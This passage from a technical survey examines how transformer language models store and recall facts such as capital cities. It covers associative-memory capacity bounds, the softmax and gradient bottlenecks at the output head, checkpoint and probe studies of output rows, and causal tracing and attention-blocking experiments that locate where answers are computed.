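The main published theorems concern a matrix that comes before the head. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) assigns each input and output token a fixed random vector of length 1. A $d\times d$ matrix has to map each input vector to one that matches the correct output vector better than any other. The output vectors serve as a head with fixed random weights, so all the learning happens in the matrix before it.

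Storing a fact here means adding the product of its output vector and its input vector, $u\,v^{\top}$. The interference between two facts depends on the product of their input overlap and their output overlap. Each overlap is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the product is about $1/d$, and $n$ facts together give interference of about $\sqrt{n}/d$. The number of facts can therefore grow almost in proportion to $d^2$, the number of weights in the matrix. Nichani and colleagues prove that storage succeeds with high probability if $d^2$ exceeds $n$ by a factor that grows only as a power of $\log n$. Making all the input vectors perpendicular would avoid interference but limit the matrix to $d$ facts.

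Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact threshold for large Gaussian vectors. Some matrix can recall all $n$ facts if $d^2$ is above $2n\ln n$, and none can if it is below. For $d = 4{,}096$, the limit is about 630,000 facts. The simple sum needs $d^2$ above $8n\ln n$, which allows only about 170,000. Barnfield and colleagues reach the higher limit by keeping the sum for most facts and reserving a small block of coordinates for rank-one corrections, one for each of the few facts with low margins. Giorlandino and colleagues reached the same threshold through a simplified version of the problem. They report that the best matrix lifts each correct score just above the highest rival, whereas the sum gives correct scores that vary widely.

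Recall need not fail drastically beyond the threshold. By Barnfield and colleagues' formula, a matrix of this size could store about 2.1 million facts and still rank nearly every right answer in the top 1 per cent. If the matrix were earlier in the model, later layers could pick the right answer from those candidates, but no layers follow the output head.

The theorem for linear memories requires every fact to have a different answer. When many facts share answers, capacity can fall to about $d$. The row calculation above gives a similar result, because if only a few tokens serve as answers, the head has only a few rows to store facts in.

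An MLP with $m$ neurons has $2md$ weights, and Nichani and colleagues prove that it can store about $md$ facts, again up to logarithmic factors. Up to those factors, it therefore stores no more facts per weight than a linear memory, but a designer can add neurons without lengthening the hidden state. Its nonlinearity also helps separate keys. In the simplest version of the construction, it raises the cosine between two keys to a power $k$, so with $k=2$ an overlap of 1/64 shrinks to 1/4,096. When Nichani and colleagues trained small linear and MLP memories to 99 per cent accuracy, the number of stored facts grew with size as predicted.

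They also trained one-layer transformers to find a subject and a relation among random tokens and return the answer. The number of facts learned grew linearly with the total number of weights, and the models could trade attention weights for MLP weights. In a simplified model, training passed through a stage where the answer depended only on the relation. At that stage, a model asked for the capital of France would name some country's capital, but not necessarily Paris.

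The theorems show that suitable weights exist for independent random vectors. They don't prove that large trained models store facts this way, and Nichani and colleagues leave open how far larger models use similar constructions. The theorems also don't measure the capacity of a trained head, whose rows can change. Counting weights gives some idea of the available room. An MLP with the common width of four times the hidden state would have 134 million weights at $d = 4{,}096$. The head in the GPT-4 example, with 411 million, would have about as many weights as three such MLPs, and a model of that width may have 32 of them. So capacity doesn't rule out storing facts in the head, but the MLPs below it have far more room.

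### The softmax bottleneck

Getting the top answer right is easier than matching the whole probability distribution. A model's logits can be arranged in a table with one row per prompt and one column per token. Finlayson and colleagues proved that this table's rank is at most $d$, so $d$ of its columns determine the rest. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts one number from each row, which can raise the rank by at most 1. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if the true log-probabilities have a rank above $d+1$, the model must get the distribution wrong on at least one prompt, however good its earlier layers are.

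This limit doesn't prevent any particular token from coming first. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, give a short proof that two dimensions are enough:

1. Place the output rows of all $V$ tokens at different points on a circle of radius 1.
2. To make token $t$ the answer, choose a hidden state that points along $t$'s row and has length $\alpha$.
3. Token $t$ then has the logit $\alpha$, and a token whose row lies at an angle $\theta$ from it has the smaller logit $\alpha\cos\theta$.
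4. As $\alpha$ grows from 0, the probability of $t$ rises smoothly from $1/V$ towards 1, so some length gives any probability in between.

With one dimension this fails, because only the tokens with the largest and smallest rows could ever lead.

A real model couldn't use the two-dimensional head. With 100,000 tokens spaced evenly around the circle, neighbouring rows would be less than 0.004 degrees apart. A lead of 1 over the nearest rival would require a hidden state about 500 million units long, and 16-bit numbers couldn't represent the differences. The proof shows only that a head can have low rank and still allow every token to be the top answer.

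More dimensions make the task much easier. Basri and Jacobs (2026) report in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a head with random rows can give accurate probabilities for the $m$ most likely tokens, for fairly large $m$. The rank of a normal head is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for a question with one right answer and a handful of plausible alternatives.

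### Whether the head discards the training signal

The facts a head could store also differ from the facts training puts there. After each prediction, the model computes a vector of errors $g$, with one entry for every logit. Each entry is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token was correct. The earlier layers receive only $W^{\top}g$, a vector of $d$ numbers, because every correction to them passes through the final hidden state. Any part of $g$ that is perpendicular to all the columns of $W$ does not reach those layers.

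Godey and Artzi measured this loss on web text for GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. Between 95 and 99 per cent of the length of $g$ lay in the part that disappears. They argue that this slows training and makes some simple patterns unlearnable.

The percentage by itself is weak evidence of harm. A random 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 128,000-dimensional space would also remove about 98 per cent of the length of a typical vector, so the figure is roughly what one would expect from the matrix's shape. But Godey and Artzi also found that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions could capture 70 per cent of the error in one Pythia model, so in principle a head could pass back much more of the signal than real heads do.

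Their main experiment trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had the same transformer layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, but the head's rank varied from 32 to 4,096. The full-rank model matched the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, about one-sixteenth of the training data. The weighted average score on six benchmarks rose with rank from 41.4 to 49.4, and the last doubling of the rank added 0.55 points.

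A low-rank head also restricts which logits the model can produce, so this experiment can't show that the lost error signal caused the damage. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two effects by keeping the ordinary logits and head updates but sending a lower-rank version of the error, rescaled to its usual size, to the layers below. A comparison model used a head of the same reduced rank for the logits, head updates and error.

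In a model with 2.26 million parameters and a hidden state of 96 numbers, halving the rank of the backward signal raised the loss by 0.059, from a baseline of 5.97. Halving the rank of the head raised it by 0.180. The first figure is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero without the random seed that Murugan used for tuning. The difference between the two effects is less uncertain.

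The part of the error that can't reach the hidden state still changes the head, because each row's update is its token's error times $h$. In another test, Murugan removed that part from the head's updates in a very small model that predicts text one byte at a time. The loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89, the largest effect in that model.

The two studies also disagree about SpamLang, an artificial language that Godey and Artzi invented. Each sequence repeats one random token, and their model failed to learn the pattern when the vocabulary was large. They count about 300 occurrences of each token in training. Murugan objects that these come in sequences of 64 copies, which leaves only about five separate sequences per token. In a simpler task with a fixed mapping between tokens, a model reached 100 per cent accuracy when trained on 128 separate examples per token, but 27 per cent when the same number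 of training positions was packed into two repetitive sequences per token.

Murugan's criticism of the evidence is convincing, but it doesn't refute the claim for large models. The main test used a model about 900 times smaller than Godey and Artzi's. Murugan, who developed the study with OpenAI's Codex, presents it as a test of causes rather than a replication at scale. Reducing the backward signal did some harm, and nobody in either study improved on ordinary training by sending the missing part of the signal back. *Copy-Paste Language Models*, an October 2026 paper, still cites the gradient bottleneck as an established observation.

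Neither study looked for individual facts in the weights, but the update rule shows where training can store them. Suppose the next word in a training text is "Canberra" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. With learning rate $\eta$, one step of plain gradient descent adds $0.8\,\eta h$ to Canberra's row. This is the simple storage rule from the start of the section, weighted by the size of the error. The same step also adjusts the layers below to move $h$ towards Canberra's row and away from the rows of rival tokens.

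If Godey and Artzi are right, the head receives the full error while the lower layers learn from a distorted version of it, so the head might do more of the learning. Murugan's results confirm that the head learns something important from the part of the error that never reaches the other layers. But the model in those results predicts single bytes, so what the head learns could be letter frequencies and spelling. Also, an update to the row for Canberra can only link that token to whatever the final hidden state encodes at that point in training, so it stores the fact in the head only if earlier layers haven't already computed the answer.

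## What trained output heads encode and what they fail to express

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Researchers can compare these to see whether the output head or the final hidden state develops first, and what the head's rows come to encode. In an October 2026 study, He and colleagues analysed 32 checkpoints from each of four models with untied embeddings: OLMo-2-7B and the Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

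### How the rows develop

An output row in Pythia-1B is a list of 2,048 numbers that mean little one by one. He and colleagues therefore looked for directions that many rows share. They fitted a sparse dictionary, a large set of directions, or features, from which a small selection adds up to roughly the right row. After centring and rescaling, the dictionary approximates token $v$'s row at checkpoint $t$ as

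$$w_v^{(t)} \approx \sum_f a_{v,f}^{(t)}\, D_f^{(t)}$$

Here $D_f^{(t)}$ is the direction of feature $f$ at that checkpoint. The weight $a_{v,f}^{(t)}$ is the same at every checkpoint, except where the feature contributes too little and the weight is set to zero. One dictionary covers all 32 checkpoints, so a researcher can follow a feature through training even as its direction and strength change. The Pythia-1B dictionary has 24,576 features, and the average row uses about 517 of them.

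A hidden state with a component along some feature raises the logits of all the tokens that use that feature. A trained head therefore treats tokens in groups, whereas an edit to a single row changes only one token's logit.

The dictionaries account for 81 to 92 per cent of the variation in the rows. But when He and colleagues replaced the finished Pythia-1B head with a version rebuilt from its dictionary, the top token stayed the same on only 70 per cent of predictions. A detail as specific as one country's capital could easily lie in the part the dictionary leaves out.

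The Pythia heads changed most between steps 512 and 1,600 of 143,000, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training. He and colleagues found this window by combining six measures of change, such as how far the features rotate, and looking for a period when all six were high at once. Randomly shifting the measures in time rarely produced a peak this strong ($p = 0.005$ for the two smaller Pythia models and 0.04 for the largest). OLMo-2-7B peaked at 1 to 3 per cent of its first training stage, but that peak could be due to chance ($p = 0.12$).

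Around the same time, the rows began to reflect what words mean. He and colleagues tested this in Pythia-160M using 35 categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into broad groups such as nouns for animals. For each category, they trained a linear probe on two-thirds of the rows and tested it on the rest. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The median accuracy rose from 49.9 per cent before the model was trained to 87.4 per cent at the end of its training, and all 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000.

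A probe might reach such a score without any information about meaning, because word classes also differ in length and frequency, which the rows encode too. A probe given only such properties predicted some categories early on, but from step 512 a probe given the rows did better. By step 1,000, all 35 categories also scored above the 95th percentile of two controls, which used randomly chosen groups of similar tokens and shuffled category labels. When the researchers kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" on the same side of the split, the final median fell only to 84.1 per cent. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the rows encode word classes.

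### Reading an early state with a later head

A model that picks the wrong word early in training may have an uninformative hidden state, or its head may not yet use what the state contains. He and colleagues separated the two by taking the state from one checkpoint and the head from another. If $h^{(t)}$ is the final hidden state at checkpoint $t$, and $w_{+}^{(s)}$ and $w_{-}^{(s)}$ are the rows for the right and wrong answers at checkpoint $s$, the right answer leads by

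$$m^{(t,s)} = h^{(t)}\cdot\left(w_{+}^{(s)} - w_{-}^{(s)}\right)$$

When $s = t$, this is the ordinary margin between the two answers. Changing $s$ with $t$ fixed replaces the head but does not change the state.

One test used prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", after which "are" should score higher than "is". At training step 1,000, Pythia-1B gave the right verb the higher logit on 80.0 per cent of prompts. Replacing its output head with the one from the end of training, while keeping the same hidden states, raised this to 92.5 per cent. This looks like evidence that the early hidden states contained the answer and that the early head failed to use it.

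However, a model's internal coordinates can drift during training, so He and colleagues also rotated the final head to match the early one as closely as possible. A rotation preserves the length of every row and the angle between any two rows, so any advantage that came from how the rows relate to one another should have remained. Accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The gain therefore depends on how the final rows line up with the early states, which makes the 92.5 per cent hard to interpret.

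Doubling one of the learned factors in a model's final normalisation and halving the matching column of the head leaves every logit unchanged. A swap combines the factors from one checkpoint with the head from another, so its result also depends partly on how each checkpoint divides the scale between its factors and its head.

The evidence from ordinary text is stronger, and it shows that the head lags behind the hidden state early in training. On Wikipedia articles in nine languages, using the step-1,000 head on Pythia-1B's step-256 states lowered the average loss by 1.50 nats, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct next token by about 4.5. For the step-512 states, the reduction was only 0.15 nats. In every language, some later head still did better than the early state's own head after alignment.

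Linear probes show the same lag. By step 512, a probe on the final hidden state of Pythia-6.9B distinguished singular from plural subjects almost perfectly. The model's own head was still at chance on the same prompts, and so was every head that He and colleagues tried from the intermediate checkpoints. Probes given only the words of the prompt, or random numbers, stayed near chance.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the final hidden state is (3, −1) after a singular subject and (3, 1) after a plural one, and the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (−0.2, 0). The margin for "are" is then −0.6 in both cases, so the model always prints "is". A probe that reads the second coordinate always identifies the subject's number correctly. Adding (0, 1) to the row for "are" changes the margins to −1.6 and 0.4, so the model gets both cases right.

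The vector (0, 1) is both the probe and the row edit. More generally, if a linear probe on the final hidden state separates two answers, adding a multiple of the probe's vector to one answer's row makes the head use the same distinction. This doesn't work for a nonlinear probe, or for one that reads an earlier layer or another position in the prompt.

The lag is also temporary. After the early reorganisation, the best head for each checkpoint's hidden states was its own or a neighbouring checkpoint's. He and colleagues also trained models with 31 million parameters, varying only the head's learning rate. The gap between the probe and the output closed by step 2,048 with the slowest head and by step 1,024 in the other runs, and final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. They trained each of these models only once, and the head held about 42 per cent of the parameters, compared with 10 per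 cent in Pythia-1B. Still, a lagging head is unlikely to be why a finished model names the wrong capital.

### Capitals that a probe finds and the head does not

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested finished models on 90 pairs of countries and capitals, using eight wordings such as "The capital of {X} is". Nadaf applied the logit lens at every layer and counted a success if the first token of the capital was among the ten highest logits. Nadaf also trained a nonlinear probe, a small network with 1,024 hidden units, to predict the same token from the hidden state, using 80 per cent of the countries for training and the rest for scoring. To measure how well a probe can do without any real link between country and capital, Nadaf trained an identical control probe on randomly reassigned capitals.

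The table gives the best layer for the head and the probe, in per cent, and how often the model's own answer contained the capital.

| Model | Head, top 10 | Probe, top 10 | Control, top 10 | Answers without examples | Answers with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Base | 5.6 | 39.6 | 12.5 | 8 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 33.3 | 30.6 | 4.2 | 14 | 86 |
| Gemma-2-9B Base | 93.3 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 42 | 100 |
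| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 82.2 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 53 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B Base | 30.0 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 14 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 5.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |

In Llama Base and Mistral Instruct, the probe identified capitals that the head did not rank near the top at any layer. In Llama Base, the probe did best at layer 2 of 32. Nadaf concludes that these models encode the capital nonlinearly, in a form the head can't decode.

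The Gemma results give reason to doubt this. The head ranked the capital in the top ten for over 80 per cent of countries, but the probe never did, probably because of how the test divides the countries. If a capital's first token never appears as an answer in training, the probe learns only to give that token a low score. So the probe can succeed on a new country only if its capital shares a first token with one from the training set, as San José does with San Salvador. Llama's 39.6 per cent may therefore reflect a country's region or language rather than its capital. The control can't rule this out, because shuffling the capitals also destroys any link between regions and first tokens.

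The control did reveal another problem when Nadaf ran the same test on the colours of objects. The probes scored 82 to 88 per cent, but the controls scored 88 to 99 per cent. There are so few common colours that a probe can usually include the right one in its top ten without any information about the object.

The head's low score in Llama Base doesn't show a lack of knowledge either, since the model gave the capital 84 per cent of the time after five examples and only 8 per cent without them. A base model may well continue a bare question with a line break or another question, in which case the lens would miss the capital because the model wasn't about to print it. The choice of token could also affect the score, since many vocabularies have separate entries for a word with and without a preceding space. Nadaf encoded each answer both ways and scored whichever gave a valid first token, which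 may not be the one the model would print.

Nadaf also tried steering, adding a vector to the hidden state while the model runs. The vector was the average difference between states after prompts with worked examples and states after bare prompts. Adding it at layer 4 of Llama Base raised accuracy to 88 per cent with the best of the eight wordings, and the best results for each wording averaged 66.5 per cent. The output head was unchanged, so its rows can evidently select the right capitals when the earlier layers supply a suitable state.

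### Three measurements of the same sentences

In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) compared models' answers, the output head and linear probes on a question of grammar. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary should leave. In "John promised Mary to leave", John should leave, although Mary's name is closer to the verb. They wrote 48 such items in English, Chinese and German, half of each kind, and tested seven models.

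On sentences of the "promised" type, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered 25.0 per cent of questions correctly. Applying the head directly to the hidden states gave 66.7 per cent accuracy, and a probe reached 90.3 per cent. Qwen3-14B Instruct chose the right paraphrase for 58.3 per cent of these sentences, while the probe scored 100 per cent.

The three scores are not fully comparable. The head's score comes from its best layer rather than the last one. The probe's score is the best over all layers and several combinations of positions, including the two names and the verb, whereas the final head receives only the state at the last position. Taking the best of so many attempts favours the probe.

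A probe can also solve the task by recognising the verb, since the answer is always the first name when the verb is "promised". When Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs missing from their training data, only the probe for the 14-billion-parameter model worked on these sentences. Smaller models may therefore encode the verb but not who is supposed to leave. Adding the direction found by a probe to the hidden state had no effect on the answers, so the models may not use that direction.

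The 14B result is the most convincing of these cases, but it is based on 24 sentences. It also concerns grammar, and its states come from sentences that contain both possible answers, whereas a model asked for Australia's capital has to supply a name that isn't in the prompt.

### A wrong top token doesn't mean lost information

Even a perfect probe result can't show that the head has discarded the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a simple counterexample:

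1. The correct answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final hidden state is a single number equal to $Z$.
2. The head gives answer 0 a logit of 0 and answer 1 a logit of $Z - 2$, which is either −2 or −1.
3. Answer 0 always has the higher logit, so the model is wrong whenever $Z$ is 1.
4. Someone who sees the logits can still work out $Z$ every time, because −2 means 0 and −1 means 1.

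A probe on the hidden state is right on every one of the model's errors, and so is a probe on the logits. In terms of entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about $Z$,

$$H(Z\mid h)\le H(Z\mid \text{logits})\le H(Z\mid \text{top token})$$

Each step can lose information but can't add any. In the example, the three values are 0, 0 and 1 bit, so all the loss occurs when the model picks the top token. Adding a constant 1.5 to the logit of answer 1 would correct every error without changing what the model encodes.

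The argument applies to real heads too. If a head $W$ has full rank, one can recover the state from the complete list of logits $z$:

$$h = (W^{\top}W)^{-1}W^{\top}z$$

Rounding aside, any information a probe can find in the final hidden state is therefore also present in the logits. If such a probe identifies the correct answer and the model's output doesn't, the output head's rows for the competing answers fail to give the correct one the highest logit.

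A few logits can still contain less information than the full hidden state. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this with Pythia-1.4B. Each prompt listed six entities with a task for each, added some filler, and asked for the task of one entity. They trained one decoder on the final hidden state and another on the logits of the 25 possible answers, then compared the two decoders on the trials the model got wrong.

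At the end of training there were 193 such errors. The decoder that used the state was right on 14.0 per cent of them and the decoder that used the logits on 18.1 per cent. The difference in log loss was 0.007 in favour of the logits, with a 95 per cent interval that included zero. There was no sign that the state held more information than the logits, but the test was weak. A random guess among the six listed tasks would be right about 17 per cent of the time, so neither decoder had clearly learned to find the answer. Each was trained on only 20 examples per answer and tested on a new wording.

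The raw logits give more information about how close the model came to the correct answer. When the model was wrong, the median gap between the highest logit and the correct answer's logit fell from 2.9 at step 1,000 to 1.6 at the end of training. The correct answer had the second-highest logit in 43 of the 193 late errors, compared with 12 of the 232 early ones. Raising the correct answer's logit by a little more than 1.6 would have corrected about half of the late errors. But the correct answer changed from prompt to prompt, so a constant bias for any one token would have helped on some trials and hurt on others.

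Some of the difficulty also arises before the head. In Pythia-1.4B, probes on the best layer ended up 31.7 percentage points more accurate than probes on the final state. Ravulapalli and Chadha added a vector at an earlier layer to move the state from the model's wrong answer towards the right one. This corrected 241 of 271 errors at the end of training, whereas a random vector of the same length corrected 21. Like the experiment with capitals, this shows that an unchanged head can produce the right answer when the state is different. It doesn't show how the model normally fails, because they needed the right answer to choose the vector.

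### What Canberra's row can reveal

Suppose a probe finds that Canberra's row belongs with the rows of other place names. One could then write the rows for Canberra and Sydney as $p + c$ and $p + s$, where $p$ is the part that place names share. On any prompt, the difference between their logits is

$$(p + c)\cdot h - (p + s)\cdot h = (c - s)\cdot h$$

The part that the two cities' rows share cancels when their logits are compared. It can help raise both logits above those of "the" or "green", but it doesn't affect which city's logit is higher. The WordNet probes measure this kind of shared property, so they don't show whether Canberra's row links it to Australia.

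Finding "Australian" in Canberra's row with a probe would be little evidence that the head stores Australia's capital, because the probe would probably find the same property in Sydney's row. Canberra's row might, however, combine "Australian" with "capital city", while Sydney's row has only the first property and Wellington's only the second. If the final hidden state contained one unit of each property, and each row had a weight of 1 for every property it carried, Canberra's logit would be 2 and the other two cities' logits would be 1. The head would then produce the answer by combining separate pieces of information, as in the stronger readings of "stored in the head".

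But suppose earlier layers have computed the answer and added 3 units along a direction that only Canberra's row uses, again with a weight of 1. Canberra's logit is now 5, and it would still be the highest even if its row lacked the other two properties. The rows are the same in both cases, so inspecting them can't show which case applies to a real model.

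## Where the answer to a capital question is computed

Researchers test whether earlier layers have already retrieved "Canberra" by changing or blocking one part of the model's computation and measuring the effect on the answer.

### Restoring one hidden state at a time

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing for factual recall in 2022. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is Seattle:

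1. The clean run uses the ordinary prompt, and the researcher saves every hidden state.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. The restored run adds noise too, but puts back one saved state at one layer and one position. The rest of the model continues from there.

If $P$ is the probability of the right answer, the total effect of the noise is $P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$, and restoring a single state recovers $P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$ of it.

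Meng and colleagues ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and added noise to the embeddings of each statement's subject. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original hidden state at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring only MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered 1.6.

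Restoring states at the last position of the prompt, in the last few layers, also had a strong effect. This tells us little, because the output head of any model turns the same final hidden state into the same logits, so restoring that state must recover the clean answer. Causal tracing also doesn't change the weights, so the head is identical in all three runs. Causal tracing alone therefore can't rule out that the head supplies part of the link between subject and answer.

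The effect at the subject is more informative. In "Australia has the capital city of", the state at "Australia" can't depend on the words "capital city", because attention doesn't reach later tokens. Anything the model retrieves there must be about Australia in general. In "The capital of Australia is", the relation comes first, so the state at "Australia" could already combine the country with the relation.

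A restored state might matter because it contains the fact, or because later layers use it to look the fact up. To find out which, Meng and colleagues restored a state but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such pattern. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies these facts to the last position. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

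### What collects at the subject's position

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used the logit lens to examine what the state at the subject contains in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens, leaving out common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost 50 per cent. They call this process subject enrichment.

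Most of the enrichment came from early MLPs. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at the subject's position reduced the share of related tokens at layer 40 by about 88 per cent. Removing attention outputs instead reduced it by less than 30 per cent. This supports the 2022 finding that MLPs matter at the subject's position, but much of their effect came from earlier layers than the peak at layer 15 might suggest.

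However, a related token may not be the right answer. Sydney would count as related to Australia, and so would Canberra. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included Jakarta but also Bangkok.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that start this process. They took 200 well-known people, places and other subjects and ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each subject, they searched for the MLP neuron with the strongest and steadiest activation at the name, using the score

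$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

after putting all neurons on a common scale. They call the winner an entity cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers, 99 per cent of these cells were in the first six layers. Australia's was neuron 8,982 in layer 1, counting from 0.

Yona and colleagues then tested whether the cells affect answers. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's cell by −3 cut a score for recalling facts about him from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test of this kind, including Australia's.

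In a second test, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the average state for all the subjects, and activated one cell. They used 109 questions for which the model ranked a correct first token in its top five when the name was present. With the subject's own cell active, the model still did so for 63.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 1.8 per cent with another subject's cell or with the average state alone. The 63.3 per cent figure is optimistic because they tried nine activation strengths for each subject and kept the best.

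Some of the listed cells may detect a word rather than a person or place. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid have the same cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the method measures activation at the end of the name. But writing "Paris" in several scripts led to the same cell, so spelling can't be the whole explanation.

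The results were much weaker in other model families. Between 33 and 40 cells per model passed the first test. Activating them restored answers for 23 of 37 subjects in OLMo-7B and 12 of 33 in OpenLLaMA-7B, but for only 5 of 40 in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In OLMo, suppressing a cell also impaired recall about the control subject.

Even in Qwen2.5, activating Australia's entity cell would not by itself select Canberra. An entity cell gives later layers access to facts about its subject in general, and the model still has to select the one that answers the question.

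### How the answer reaches the last position

The attention part of each layer consists of several attention heads, which have nothing to do with the output head despite the name. Each one computes its own weights over the positions in the prompt and adds its own vector to the residual stream. At the last position, that vector is

$$a = \sum_k \alpha_k\, M x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the normalised state at position $k$, $\alpha_k$ is the weight the attention head gives it, and $M$ is a matrix that determines what the attention head writes about the tokens it attends to.

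Geva and colleagues blocked this route by setting the attention weights from the last position to the subject's positions to zero. They did this for nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. So information about the relation seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

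Causal tracing tests which states can restore an answer, while blocking attention tests when information moves between positions. Information can move indirectly, through another position, before the blocked layers, which is one reason Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once.

Multiplying attention's output in each layer by the output head shows what attention moves. In GPT-2 XL, the answer was the top token in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of the prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP outputs. In the subject's state at those layers, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average. Attention therefore selects the answer from the information about the subject, rather than simply copying a state in which the answer already ranks first.

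Some attention heads seem to store facts. In 30.2 per cent of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the matrix $M$ of some attention head linked one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer. Geva and colleagues tested this using the tokens' raw input vectors and counted a link if the answer ranked in the top ten. These results changed the 2022 view that MLPs stored the facts and attention only moved them.

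### A capital question in GPT-2 small

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, answers capital questions. They combined 15 countries with 15 wordings, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". To measure each head's influence, they replaced the heads' outputs, one head at a time, with that head's average over all the prompts, which removes the information about which country the prompt names. Head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10, again counting from 0, had by far the most influence.

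Both attention heads mainly attend to the country and copy its name to the last position, but the layer 9 head also maps countries to capitals. When Lv and colleagues multiplied the state at the country's name by this head's matrix $M$ and applied the output head, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. Some capitals appeared even when they used the country's raw input vector instead. The layer 9 head was inactive in tasks that didn't involve countries. The layer 10 head had no such mapping and was active in many different tasks.

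After layer 9, the country still had a higher logit than its capital. The capital overtook it only after layer 10's MLP had added its output. The output head uses the same rows to score the state before and after this step, so the change in order must come from what the MLP added. This is good evidence that GPT-2 small's output head does not turn "France" into "Paris" by itself.

How the MLP does this is less clear. Its output was almost perpendicular to the output rows of both the country and the capital, with cosines of 0.048 and 0.034. Lv and colleagues therefore projected it onto the plane containing the two rows. The projection had a cosine of 0.361 with the capital's row minus the country's row. This is weak evidence, because a random direction in that plane would have a cosine at least this high 38 per cent of the time.

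They then used linear regression to split the MLP's output into multiples of its inputs plus a constant vector. The constant had a cosine of 0.946 with the same difference, which a random direction would match about 10 per cent of the time. If the constant is the same for every prompt, as the regression implies, it can favour capitals over countries in general but can't favour Paris over Rome. That preference would have to come from the other terms, which include the output of the attention head in layer 9.

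The last layer then made the capital less likely. Its attention heads added common words such as "and", and its MLP pushed the state towards an average token. Removing both effects raised the capital's average probability from 5.53 to 25.93 per cent. On a single prompt with those probabilities, raising the capital's logit by about 1.8 would produce the same increase. A low logit at the output can partly reflect suppression in the last layer rather than missing knowledge. Lv and colleagues report the same suppression in every model they studied, up to Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters.

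### Dividing a logit among components

Because the output head is linear, a researcher can divide any logit among the input vector, the attention heads and the MLPs, a method known as direct logit attribution. Let $c$ stand for the vector that one component adds to the last position, $g$ for the learned factors in the final normalisation and $s$ for the number by which RMSNorm divides. Then

$$z_t = \sum_c \frac{(w_t \odot g)\cdot c}{s}$$

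where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Replacing $w_t$ with $w_a - w_b$ gives each component's contribution to the margin between two tokens. LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, but one can subtract it from each component separately.

This treats $s$ as fixed, but $s$ depends on all the components together. If removing one of them lowers $s$ by 10 per cent, the contributions of the others grow by 11 per cent. Later layers may also respond to the removal, and direct logit attribution leaves out these indirect effects.

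Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used the method to study conflicts between a model's memorised facts and its prompt. Each prompt stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the real one. Combining 248 countries with a range of false capitals gave 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4B gave the memorised city 43 per cent of the time and the city from the prompt 26 per cent.

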